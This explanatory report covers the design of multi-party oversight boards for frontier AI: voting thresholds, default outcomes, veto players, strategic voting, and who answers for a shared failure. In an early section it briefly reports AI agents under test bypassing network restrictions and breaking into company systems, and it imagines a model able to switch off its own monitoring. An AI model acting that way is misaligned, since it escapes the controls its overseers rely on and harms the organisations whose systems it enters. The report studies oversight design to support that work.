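# Accountability and Decisiveness in Multi-Party Oversight Bodies for Frontier AI

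## What multi-party oversight bodies are and how they can fail

A multi-party oversight body is a board, council or commission whose members come from several interests, usually some mix of governments, companies, independent experts and the public. Together they judge or limit what others do with a technology. In late 2026 politicians and AI companies were considering how to oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. They had to settle who should be able to stop a dangerous model and who should be held responsible if nobody does.

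Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking much the same thing. In November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. According to the summary in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to go on training new ones at all. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Most of the argument is about whether to require this.

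In September, six technology executives signed a White House accord that nobody can enforce in court, the Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord leaves the checking to each company's own staff, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's directors. California's governor endorsed a stronger measure in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, but the legislature would first have to create that power. President Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, but he named no members and did not explain how it would work. Whether such a committee regulates or only holds discussions depends mostly on its rules, which could fit on a page.

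### Deciding in time, and answering for it

Decisiveness is the ability of a body to make a decision that takes effect while it can still change the outcome. Acting in time is the hard part. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI development, includes the same time condition in its definition of control and describes a case in which time ran out. Between May and July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. They took about two months despite having full access, and an outside board waiting for their report would have been further behind.

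Accountability is the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and attach consequences. Explaining alone is only answerability. A board that publishes its minutes is answerable, but it is accountable only if someone who reads them can reverse a decision, dismiss a member or cut the budget. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person on every consequential decision, but they add that "the name is decoration" if the record can change nothing.

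A made-up case shows how a body can lack both. Suppose a board of nine oversees the release of new models, with three members each from AI companies, governments, and universities and public-interest groups. The board meets on the first of each month, and it needs six votes to halt or withdraw a model. On the 6th, an outside tester warns the board that a new model can switch off its own monitoring. The company plans to release the model on the 10th, and the board's charter has no procedure for a special meeting. By the time the board meets on the 1st, customers have been using the model for three weeks. Five members vote to withdraw it and four vote against, so it stays on the market.

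Two months later the model does serious damage. The five point out that they voted to stop it. The four reply that the evidence looked weak at the time and that the model was already out. The tester sent the warning, and the company broke no rule. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome that many people contributed to.

The missed Tuesday was a failure of decisiveness, and the shrugging afterwards was a failure of accountability. A board can have either problem without the other. If the same nine members had published their votes with reasons, and faced dismissal for bad ones, they would have been accountable but still three weeks late. If the chair had been able to halt any model by telephone without ever explaining why, the board would have been quick, but nobody could have told whether she had stopped a danger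 or done a rival company a favour.

### Why seat several parties at all

One official with the power to act alone could have stopped the release on Friday evening, and her name would have been on the order. California's recommendations lean toward giving one official this power. Dividing it among nine seats therefore needs a good justification.

One reason to include several parties is legitimacy. A shutdown can lose a company a great deal of money and deprive its customers of a tool they rely on, and people more readily accept a decision that hurts them if someone on their side took part in making it. The International Labour Organization follows this principle by including representatives of workers, employers and governments. So did the World Commission on Dams, which the World Bank and a conservation union set up in 1998 after growing opposition to large dams. Its twelve members ranged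 from dam operators to grassroots campaigners. Critics object that nobody elects these "stakeholders", and that founders often pick a person first and decide afterwards which group that person represents.

A more practical reason is that judging a frontier model takes knowledge of machine learning, security, law and whatever field the danger lies in, and no single party has all of it. A California ballot measure, summarised by the Attorney General in *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), would fill the seats on its oversight body solely on this basis, with seven appointed members who each have a specified expertise. But the people who know a model best tend to work for the company that built it.

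Distrust is another reason for a shared body. Each AI company can slow its own work but not that of its competitors, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, and the same holds between countries. None of them wants to give a rival, or a referee chosen by a rival, the power to slow them down. A shared body lets each watch the others. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1987 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. That agreement set up mutual inspection, not a joint board, but the motive was similar.

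The last reason is capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. It need not involve bribery. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) quotes a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. If three groups each hold a third of the seats, a company that wins over one group still lacks a majority. This only helps if the seats are independent of one another. Three professors with research grants from the same company effectively count as one seat. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

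These reasons favor different board designs. A board with more seats is more legitimate, but experts are scarce, which favors a small board. Distrust is the most troublesome reason, because a party that trusts nobody else will ask for a veto, and a board may never act if every party has one.

### The parts of an oversight body

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives the most detailed early list of design choices, though for a narrower kind of body, a board that an AI company sets up to improve its own conduct. The list covers the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making process and resources, and whether its decisions should be binding. When outsiders hold real power over a company, the list must also cover what happens when the body decides nothing and who can overturn the decisions it does make. The Californian shutdown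 plan, described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, provides examples of both.

| Part | What the founders have to settle | An actual or proposed answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | Who sits, who picks them, for how long | Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, had 22 members on three-year terms | Schuett and colleagues |
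| Decision rule | How many members, or which ones, must agree, and how many must attend | Meta's board: a majority of the members present | Schuett and colleagues |
| Default outcome | What happens if the body, or whoever reviews it, does nothing | A Californian shutdown order would take effect at once and stand while a court reviews it | UA.News |
| Powers | Whether the body can advise, publish, certify or stop | Microsoft's AETHER Committee advises the company's leadership | Schuett and colleagues |
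| Information | What members see, and whether the company chooses it | Californian verifiers would give regulators unredacted findings | UA.News |
| Funding | Who pays, and whether they can stop paying | Meta funds a trust several years ahead; the board's budget was $20 million a year | Schuett and colleagues |
| Removal | Who can dismiss a member, and on what grounds | Only by a special majority, for a special reason, and never for a decision on substance | Schuett and colleagues |
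| Appeal | Who can overturn a decision, and how fast | Developers could ask a Californian court for a temporary injunction | UA.News |

Schuett and colleagues warn that the details of voting rules matter, because too high a majority or quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid vote) "could bias the board towards inaction". For example, a ten-member board might require a two-thirds majority and have seven members present for a vote. If the rule means two-thirds of those present, five votes pass a motion. If it means two-thirds of the whole board, the motion needs all seven votes, so any member present can block it.

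The default outcome can matter even more, and the 2023 list has no separate entry for it. Suppose the ten members split five to five on whether to release a new model. The same vote blocks the release if the company needs the board's approval, but allows it if the company may proceed unless the board objects.

Meeting schedules also limit how quickly a board can act. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council planned four meetings a year, and the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers, held two official ones. A warning that arrives on a random day waits on average half the gap between meetings, about six weeks under the first schedule and three months under the second. Meta's board must give eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting but only two days' notice of a remote one, and it can waive the two days in an imminent emergency. Schuett and colleagues add that a board could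 not respond properly to an emergency if it could meet only when the company asked.

Oversight bodies' powers range from mild to severe. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sorted the possible jobs of an international body, from building scientific consensus and setting standards to auditing, licensing and controlling inputs such as computer chips. The more severe powers include stop authority, the power to halt a training run, a release or a running system. A body without stop authority can still embarrass a company. When Axon announced Taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting its ethics board, nine of the eleven members publicly resigned. Even when a contract makes a board's rulings binding, the worst legal consequence for a company that ignores them is a claim for breach of contract, according to Schuett and colleagues, and a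 company in a race might decide to pay.

Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't address who oversees the board, beyond suggesting a central body to oversee the various ethics boards. This gap is the accountability problem. As Rosenbacke and colleagues write, "There is no last checker, only the next one", so adding another layer moves the problem up a level without solving it.

### Whether more committees make it worse

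Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* argues against adding layers of oversight. It criticizes an unnamed consultancy's white paper on how companies should adopt generative AI, which recommends at least seven committees or similar structures, including a governance committee, an ethics board and a "Reputation Response Team". Each committee with the power to approve a project adds a wait for its next meeting and another chance of a veto. Adding committees also dilutes responsibility. When seven bodies review a decision, the members of each assume that somebody else has examined it carefully, and they all approve it. The result can be "governance theater", which produces plenty of documents but no scrutiny.

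The essay contains no data, though the claim about delay is easy to check with arithmetic. Three committees in a row cost about six weeks on average if each meets monthly, and four and a half months if each meets quarterly. (The essay also counts post-implementation review among the hurdles, but that normally comes after launch and so should delay nothing.)

The committees in the essay all have to approve a project before it can go ahead, so their slowness makes them too cautious. If a frontier AI company may release a model unless a board stops it, a slow board is too permissive, because the company can release the model before the board acts. The essay's point about scattered responsibility applies in both cases, since members can hide behind one another.

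There is still a case for layers of oversight. The essay allows that healthcare and finance might benefit from deliberate friction. Schuett and colleagues concede that an ethics board mostly supports or duplicates others' work, but they think the lost efficiency is worth it when the stakes are high. However, they share the Stanford essay's concern that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they are counting on the board. Argument alone cannot settle whether a second layer catches the first layer's mistakes or encourages them, because that depends on how people behave.

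### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show which rules make deadlock or blame-shifting possible, given assumptions about what the members want, but not how often either happens. Experiments can show cause and effect because they change one rule and hold the others fixed, but the participants are usually strangers playing for small sums. A voting record shows how often a real body failed to decide, but it omits proposals that nobody brought because they were sure to lose. Case histories show who knew what and when, and they are the best guide to how a rule works under pressure, but one case cannot show that a different design would have done better. A design proposal shows only what its drafters think would work. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the theories they draw on explain why their measures take the form they do but do not establish that the measures will work.

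## Theory: how voting rules and defaults decide whether a body acts

### The cost of agreeing and the cost of losing

The founders of an oversight body have to decide how many of its members must agree before it can act. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analyzed this kind of choice by imagining a person who picks a group's voting rule before she knows what the group will vote on or which side she will take. She expects that the group will sometimes do something that hurts her, which Buchanan and Tullock called an external cost, and that she will spend time and effort on reaching agreement, which they called a decision-making cost.

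External costs, which a decision imposes on people who didn't agree to it, fall as the voting rule gets stricter. They reach zero under unanimity, because any member can refuse a proposal that would hurt them. Decision-making costs rise as the rule gets stricter, and they rise steeply near unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock explain why in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the chapter that contains their model. If a rule requires five votes out of nine and one of the five asks for too much, the other four can find someone else. If it requires all nine, nobody can be replaced, and the most stubborn members get the best terms. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

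The voting rule people prefer depends on the subject. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to accept slow decisions in exchange for something close to a veto when a decision could take away someone's property. Their example is a zoning board that needs the consent of nearly all the neighbors before it changes what an owner may build. An AI company that has spent billions of dollars on a model could reasonably make the same argument.

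Buchanan and Tullock also distinguish a rule that lets any member act for the whole group from one that gives that power to a single named person. They expect the first to do more damage, because any member who wants something at the others' expense can order it. They concede in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that a dictator is the most efficient arrangement if only decision-making costs are considered.

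The voting model includes only people who have a vote. If a released AI system harms someone with no seat on the board, a rule requiring unanimity among members does not protect that person, and may be why the board did not stop the release.

### How vetoes shrink the room for change

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, asked how much a political system can change. He defined a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The potential for change falls as the number of veto players rises and as their positions move further apart.

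A simple example shows why. Suppose a standard for testing frontier models can range from 0 (no tests) to 10 (very strict) and now stands at 3. Each party accepts any change that brings the standard closer to its own ideal. A safety institute with a veto and an ideal of 6 accepts anything between 3 and 9. If university experts with an ideal of 7 also get a veto, the range of possible changes stays the same, because they accept everything the institute accepts. If a company with an ideal of 4 also gets a veto, the range shrinks to between 3 and 5, because the company accepts nothing above 5. If a second company with an ideal of 2 gets one too, no change is possible, because it accepts only a lower standard and the others accept only a higher one.

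The university experts made no difference because the institute's position already covered theirs. adambrown.info's *Tsebelis veto players*, a set of reading notes, calls a veto player in this position "absorbed". Many vetoes can therefore be less of an obstacle than they look, and a single veto can be enough to block everything, depending on who holds it.

Tsebelis adds that when a veto player is a group that decides by majority, it is harder to move if its members think alike. For example, if three companies share a veto and disagree with one another, a proposal needs to win over only two of them, but if all three want the same thing, a proposal that one opposes will be opposed by the others too.

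On a board that needs six votes out of nine, no single member is a veto player, but any four members can block a decision by voting together against it. Whether this blocking power is good depends on the status quo they are protecting.

### The joint-decision trap

*The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988) offers an explanation for why the European Community of the 1980s neither fell apart nor moved forward. The explanation rests on two features the Community shared with German federalism: member governments took part directly in central decisions, and those decisions had to be unanimous in practice.

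The effect of a unanimity rule depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. When they first sign up, the default is that each carries on alone, so nobody joins without expecting to gain, and the rule looks fair. Once they have a common policy, the default is that it stays in force, even if circumstances have changed and only one member still likes it. Scharpf wrote that theorists of unanimity had generally neglected this point, and he credited Elinor Ostrom with raising it.

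His main example was the Common Agricultural Policy. It guaranteed high prices, at first partly because Germany insisted on them to protect its farmers. Farmers responded by producing enormous surpluses. European consumers paid far more than the world price for food, and their taxes also paid to buy, store and dispose of the surpluses. Almost everyone considered the policy a failure, but the unanimity requirement made it very hard to undo.

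Members can also lose the power to act separately. A common market only works if governments stop making their own rules for it, so when the group cannot agree on how to solve a problem, its members may not be allowed to solve it alone. If a treaty gave one international body sole authority to test frontier models and required unanimous agreement on every new test, a single member could block a test for a new danger. The other governments could not run the test themselves, so they would be worse off than if they had never signed.

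Scharpf thought unanimity could work if members treat a decision as a shared problem, and that a sense of common vulnerability helped some small European countries to do so. But he expected most groups to end up bargaining, with no member accepting less than it already has. Members can sometimes pay the losers to agree, but this is difficult when the costs of a policy are certain and its benefits are diffuse and uncertain. Halting an AI model fits that description fairly well, because the company can estimate its lost sales but nobody can prove that an accident would otherwise have happened.

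The trap also persists because the governments that hold vetoes have to agree to give them up. Scharpf found that they would rather accept a bad compromise on policy than do so. *No exit from the joint decision trap* (Scharpf, 2005) describes how a German commission set up in 2003 to reform the federal system failed to agree. The European record is more mixed than his theory suggests. Governments extended majority voting in 1986, which he doubted would matter much, and later treaties extended it much further. Some members, including France under de Gaulle and Britain under Thatcher, also got their way by threatening to leave, a tactic that works best for members the others most need to keep.

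### Who gains from a deadlock

The default outcome stands when a vote fails, so members who prefer it need only enough votes to block a proposal, while their opponents need enough to pass it.

When a board of nine needs six votes to act, the default determines how many members a company must persuade to release its model, even if the members and the evidence stay the same. If the company may release the model unless the board halts it, it needs four supporters, because the other five members cannot reach six votes. If it must wait for the board's approval, it needs six.

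The side that prefers the default can also win without persuading anybody. It can ask for another round of tests, question the procedure or stay away from a meeting. Scharpf observed that under a unanimity rule, open confrontation suits defenders of the status quo, because only their opponents need an agreement.

A bare-majority rule comes closest to treating both sides equally. With nine members present, five votes decide the matter whichever way the question is put. If one member is absent and the rest split evenly, the default again determines the outcome.

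If nearly all models are safe and delay is expensive, it makes sense to put the burden on whoever wants to stop a model, rather than halt every model the board has not approved. The choice between these defaults depends on how often a halt is warranted, how well members can tell when it is, and how bad each kind of mistake would be. With figures for all three, a board's designers can calculate which default is better.

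### A worked example with nine members

Suppose nine members each study a model and vote on whether to halt it. When a halt is warranted, each votes for it with probability 0.7. When it is not, each still votes for it with probability 0.2. They judge independently, so one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. If *p* is the probability that one member votes to halt, the probability that at least *k* of the nine do so is

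H(k, p) = Σ C(9, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(9 − j), summed from j = k to j = 9,

where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of nine. Setting *p* to 0.7 gives the chance of a warranted halt, and setting it to 0.2 gives the chance of a needless one.

Now suppose that 10% of models warrant a halt, that missing one costs 100, and that a needless halt costs 5. The expected loss per model is

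L(k) = 0.1 × 100 × [1 − H(k, 0.7)] + 0.9 × 5 × H(k, 0.2).

| Votes needed to halt | Same rule, as votes needed to approve | Chance of halting when warranted | Chance of halting needlessly | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | about 100% | 87% | 3.90 |
| 3 | 7 | 99.6% | 26% | 1.22 |
| 4 | 6 | 97% | 9% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5 | 90% | 2% | 1.08 |
| 6 | 4 | 73% | 0.3% | 2.72 |
| 9 | 1 | 4% | almost nil | 9.60 |

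With no board, the loss would be 10. A board of nine fairly competent members that must be unanimous to halt a model reduces that loss by only 4%. A single official with the same judgment as each member would have an expected loss of 3.90.

The best rule is to halt a model when at least four of the nine board members vote to halt, even if the other five vote against it. A missed halt is twenty times as bad as a needless one, so the board should halt a model whenever the probability that a halt is warranted is above about 5%. Before the vote, the odds that a halt is warranted are 1 to 9. Each vote to halt multiplies those odds by 3.5 (0.7 divided by 0.2), and each vote against multiplies them by 0.375 (0.3 divided by 0.8). The probability that a halt is warranted is therefore about 11% after four votes to halt and five against, but only 1.3% after three votes to halt and six against.

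The second column shows the effect of the default. If a company needs six of the nine votes to release a model, four members can block it. "Halt unless six approve" therefore has the lowest loss in the table, 0.64, compared with 2.72 for "release unless six halt". The default matters even more under unanimity. Requiring all nine members to approve a release stops practically every dangerous model and 87% of the safe ones, while requiring all nine to agree on a halt stops almost nothing.

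People who disagree about how bad each error is will choose different rules. With the other figures unchanged, four votes remains the best rule if a missed halt is between about 8 and 75 times as bad as a needless one. Below that range, five votes or more would be better. If a missed halt were less than about three times as bad, "release unless six halt" would be better than "halt unless six approve". Much of the disagreement over defaults is about this ratio, which nobody has measured for frontier AI.

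### Committees as filters

The nine-member example is a special case of a model in Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), in which organizations screen projects and sometimes reject good ones or accept bad ones. Requiring more votes for acceptance makes them less likely to accept bad projects but more likely to reject good ones. In the example, the "project" is a halt, so rejecting a good project means leaving a dangerous AI model on the market.

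Their general condition for the best threshold *k* in a committee of *n* members is

r^(n − k) · q^k ≥ β ≥ r^(n − k + 1) · q^(k − 1).

Here *q* is 3.5 and *r* is 0.375, the two multipliers from the example. β is 4.5 divided by 10, or 0.45. The numerator is the share of models that do not warrant a halt times the harm from a needless halt, and the denominator is the share that do warrant a halt times the harm from missing one. The condition holds for a threshold of four votes, where it is 1.11 ≥ 0.45 ≥ 0.12, and fails for every other threshold.

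Sah and Stiglitz showed that majority rule is best in the special case where members are equally prone to both errors and β is 1. A designer who picks a simple majority because it seems neutral is in effect assuming both conditions hold. They also found that the best threshold rises more slowly than the size of the committee. A board of 21 members with the same abilities should halt a model on nine votes.

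They compared committees with two other arrangements. In a hierarchy, a project passes from one level to the next, and every level must approve it. In what they called a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one person approves it. If their judgment is the same, nine offices that must each sign off on a halt in turn will stop as many models as a unanimous committee of nine. The offices do less work, because later ones need not study a proposed halt that an earlier one has rejected.

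### When members share the same evidence

Independence is the weakest assumption in the example. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, pointed out that jurors do not observe guilt or innocence directly. They all see the same body of evidence, as do members of many expert panels. An AI board might have only the developer's own test report to go on, and a misleading report would mislead every member at once.

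Suppose that one dangerous model in five produces a clean report, and that each member then votes to halt only 20% of the time, as they would for a safe model. If members vote to halt 82.5% of the time when the report does show the danger, each still votes to halt 70% of dangerous models overall, the same rate as before. But the four-vote rule now catches 82% of dangerous models instead of 97%, and the expected loss rises from 0.64 to 2.23. A five-vote rule would have a slightly lower expected loss, 2.14, so the best threshold also depends on whether members' errors are independent.

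Adding members does not solve this. With any sensible threshold, a board of a thousand would catch the four-fifths of dangerous models whose reports are honest and miss the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* says that "the group cannot beat the facts". Members can also copy one another. In the extreme case, where eight members of a nine-member board always follow the chair, the board judges no better than the chair alone but still has the running costs of nine officials. A second source of evidence, such as a tester whom the company does not choose, could help more than several extra members.

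### When members vote strategically

The example also assumes that members vote for what they believe. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer challenged this assumption in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), a paper about juries. When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict. So a juror who has doubts may reason that if her vote matters, the other eleven have seen something she missed, and she votes to convict. If the others reason the same way, an innocent defendant loses the protection that unanimity seemed to offer.

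The same thing can happen on the board of nine. Assume that all members care about the same harms and that a halt needs all nine votes. A member who sees no danger knows that her vote matters only if the other eight have voted to halt. If they voted honestly, the odds that a halt is warranted are more than 900 to 1, even after she accounts for her own doubts, so she should vote to halt. But once every member who sees no danger votes this way, a vote to halt is much weaker evidence of danger.

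The process settles where members who see no danger vote to halt about 96% of the time. The board then halts 89% of dangerous models and 72% of safe ones. If members voted honestly under the same rule, it would halt 4% of dangerous models and almost no safe ones. (In another stable outcome, nobody ever votes to halt, because a single vote would achieve nothing.) So a rule that seems to make halting very difficult can lead the board to halt most safe models. The four-vote rule avoids this problem because a member whose vote decides the outcome does best to follow her own evidence.

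Sah and Stiglitz also considered strategic members and concluded that they would vote honestly whatever the threshold. In their model, members could only follow their evidence or vote against it. Feddersen and Pesendorfer reached a different result because their jurors could also ignore their evidence, and did.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model leaves out discussion and treats any failure to convict as an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) examines what happens when jurors can talk or when a split jury leads to a mistrial. It identifies conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule. A mistrial adds a third outcome, and a divided board could have a similar one if it ordered more tests and voted again, so that neither side wins by blocking.

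In *Judging the Jury Vote*, Chen (2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports evidence of strategic voting, with many subjects under a unanimity rule voting to convict against their own information.

### When members vote for whoever sent them

So far, all nine members have wanted the same thing and disagreed only about the facts. But members of a multi-party body often have a principal, meaning the government, company or organization that appointed them and may expect their loyalty. Suppose that three of the nine come from AI companies and never vote for a halt. Under the four-vote rule, the share of dangerous models the board catches falls from 97% to 74%. Under a six-vote rule, a halt needs the votes of all six other members, and the share falls from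 73% to 12%.

The founders could compensate by lowering the threshold to three votes. The six remaining members would then catch 93% of dangerous models. But the founders would have to know in advance who will vote on instructions. If they are wrong and all nine members are honest, the three-vote rule halts 26% of safe models. Strategic voting theory does not help either, because a member who wants a different outcome has no reason to use her colleagues' votes to guide her own.

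### When the decision takes time

In the example, a vote is instant and costs nothing. Sah and Stiglitz noted that committees are faster than people who review a case one after another, because the members can all study it at once. But if each of nine members needs an hour to explain her view, a joint meeting takes nine hours, and one-on-one conversations held one after another take 72.

Those hours matter little compared with a wait of several weeks for the next meeting. Suppose a third of the damage from a dangerous model happens before the board votes. Even with its best rule, the board's expected loss rises from 0.64 to about 3.9, which is no better than the expected loss with one official who judges as well as any single member but acts at once. If any more of the damage happens before the vote, the official is the better choice.

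This comparison assumes that the model is already on the market while the board deliberates. If the company has to wait for approval, the model does no damage in the meantime, but every safe model is released late. If the wait does a third as much harm as a needless halt, the expected loss is about 2.0, roughly half the loss when the model is released first. If the wait does as much harm as a needless halt, the expected loss is about 4.8, and the board does more harm than a single official would.

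## Theory: why shared decisions leave nobody answerable

### The problem of many hands

Every member of the nine-person board that left a dangerous model on the market had an excuse. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He proposed judging each person by what they did, and rejected the usual responses of blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group.

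One simple rule is to blame the person at the top, as when ministers answer for their departments. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observed that a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the ritual often ends the search for the people who made the mistakes. The rule suits a board even less well than a ministry, because the chair has one vote in nine and cannot tell her colleagues how to vote. Dismissing her might punish someone who voted the right way.

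One way to blame the whole group is to fine the organization. Outsiders then don't have to find out who did what, but an oversight body has no shareholders, so the fine would fall on whoever funds it, perhaps the taxpayers it failed to protect. Another is to hold every member personally liable for the whole result. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, considers this unfair in most organizations. His example is a fraud at Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, where it matters whether someone ordered the secret accounts, tolerated them or merely processed data. He makes an exception for small bodies that decide together, such as cabinets, and a board of nine is one such body. Joint liability would have given the five members who wanted to withdraw the model a strong reason to win over a sixth, but it would also have removed them from the board for losing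 the vote.

Judging each member by her contribution takes more work. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applies two tests: whether the person's action or omission was a cause of the outcome, and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

An action normally counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test works for the board's actual vote. Withdrawal needed six votes and got five, so each of the four opposing votes was pivotal, meaning that it changed the result given how the others voted. But if three members had voted to withdraw the model and six against, no single opponent could have changed the result, and all six could truthfully say so. By this test, each member is less to blame for a mistake when more of them vote for it.

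Thompson rejects the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway, because if it clears one person, it clears all the others in turn, and nobody is responsible. He therefore adopts a broader test from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, which asks whether the act would have been necessary if no other sufficient act had been present. Four votes are enough to block a withdrawal, so if we set aside two of the six opposing votes, each of the remaining four is necessary. Any two could be set aside, so all six members count as causes.

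The excuses of ignorance and compulsion are easier to answer. Ignorance excuses a member only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent, and a member who read only the developer's own report should have known that such reports can leave things out. A member who says she had no choice usually had choices but disliked them. If she says the charter gave the board no way to meet early, it is fair to ask whether she ever proposed changing the charter.

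Even so, Thompson accepts that the blame we can fairly assign to individuals often adds up to less than the harm. Four votes cast on weak evidence seem too minor to account for a disaster. He proposes "design responsibility", which means giving named people the job of monitoring the organization's structure and fixing or reporting its defects. If monthly meetings turn out to be too slow, one of these people should have noticed. Thompson admits that this involves even more people. It also needs overseers who are both independent and well informed, which is difficult because inside knowledge often comes from friends in the organization.

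### When a committee assigns the blame

The bodies that investigate disasters are often multi-party too. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a commission of ten members from both parties. The commission stated in its report that it did not aim to assign individual blame. According to Thompson, one of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". The balance between the parties may have helped the report's reception, but it also made naming anyone risky for the commission. Thompson thinks that avoiding names weakened the commission's advice. The commission complained that "information was not shared" without identifying who should have shared it, so a reformer could not tell which job to redesign.

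The ten-member commission on the financial crisis that began in 2007 had nearly the opposite problem. It split along party lines, and the majority listed so many culprits that dissenters objected, "When everything is important, nothing is." The seven-member commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, made up mostly of independent experts, did somewhat better. It traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by three companies, though it too avoided blaming particular people.

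Three cases are too few to show that experts assign blame better than politicians do, and an oil well may be easier to investigate than a banking system. But an AI oversight board investigating its own failures would be in a worse position than the September 11 commission, because its members would have to blame one another.

### Whom a board member answers to

Bovens treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or institution the actor answers to. The actor tells the forum what she did, the forum questions and judges her, and she may then face consequences. These can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot punish an agency but can expose it, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

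Under this definition, Bovens classifies consulting stakeholders, or giving them seats, as participation, although founders of multi-party bodies often count it as accountability. Stakeholders can influence a decision before the board makes it, but nobody has to justify the decision afterwards, so a board can represent every interest in the industry without being accountable to anyone.

A seat-holder could be accountable to several forums. Suppose a trade association of AI companies nominates one of the board's nine members, and the board publishes its votes.

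| Stage | The board | The trade association | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Hears her reasons at meetings | Hears whatever she tells it privately | Sees her vote, and her reasons if the board publishes them |
| Questioning | At the next meeting | Whenever it likes | Only through a legislature or the press |
| Judgment | Did she follow the charter? | Did she protect our members? | Did she keep us safe? |
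| Consequence | Disapproval, unless the charter lets colleagues remove her | No second term, and perhaps no job afterwards | Bad publicity |

She answers most fully to the trade association, although the public bears most of the danger. Publishing more would improve only the top row of the public's column. To change the bottom row, the founders would have to take the power of reappointment away from the sponsor.

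People disagree about who the proper forum is. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish a delegation model, in which power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power, from a participation model, in which they answer to the people their decisions affect. A member who votes against her sponsor to protect the public does badly by the delegation model but well by the participation model.

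Board members do not always side with the sponsors who appointed them. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* (Schillemans and Bovens 2011) used documents and interviews to study the supervisory boards of five Dutch public agencies. A minister appointed the members, but they denied representing him. "I am not here to help the minister," one said. When the ministry and an agency disagreed, the boards usually sided with the agency. Dutch rules forbade the members to seek or accept instructions, but a trade association's nominee to an AI board might not be bound by such a rule. The Dutch members' independence from the minister is encouraging, but an AI board that sided with the companies it oversees would be close to being captured by them.

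### Too many masters

In what economists call the multiple principal problem, one agent works for several principals who want different things. Each principal tries to steer it toward their own goals, and none has enough reason to supervise the agent properly.

Suppose five governments share an oversight body. An annual review of its work would cost $3 million and would save each government $2 million by catching mistakes. The review is worth $10 million to the five together, but any government that paid for it alone would lose $1 million, so each waits for another to pay. If the review saved each government $4 million instead, any of them would gain by paying for it alone, but several might do so without consulting the others and buy the same information several times.

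The agent can exploit this by taking its case to whichever principal is most sympathetic, or by telling each that another one insisted. Schillemans and Bovens quote Robert Keohane's remark that a clever agent may prefer to multiply its principals, "so that accountability is eroded in practice". The principals can shift blame too. After one Dutch policy crisis, a ministry wrote to parliament that the agency's board should have done its work better. An official later admitted to the researchers that this was untrue.

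Another source of trouble is that people mean different things by accountability. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, separates five meanings:

- Transparency: did the organization reveal what it did?
- Liability: did it face consequences?
- Controllability: did it do what its principal wanted?
- Responsibility: did it follow the rules?
- Responsiveness: did it meet the needs of the people it serves?

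An AI board could easily face demands for all five at once. A government might order it to keep a dangerous finding secret while campaigners want the finding published. Its charter might require it to withdraw a model while hospitals that use the model ask it to keep the model available. Koppell, who studied this problem at ICANN, the body that manages the internet's address system, calls the result "multiple accountabilities disorder". An organization with this disorder obeys its principals for a while, then tries to please its customers, and ends up satisfying nobody.

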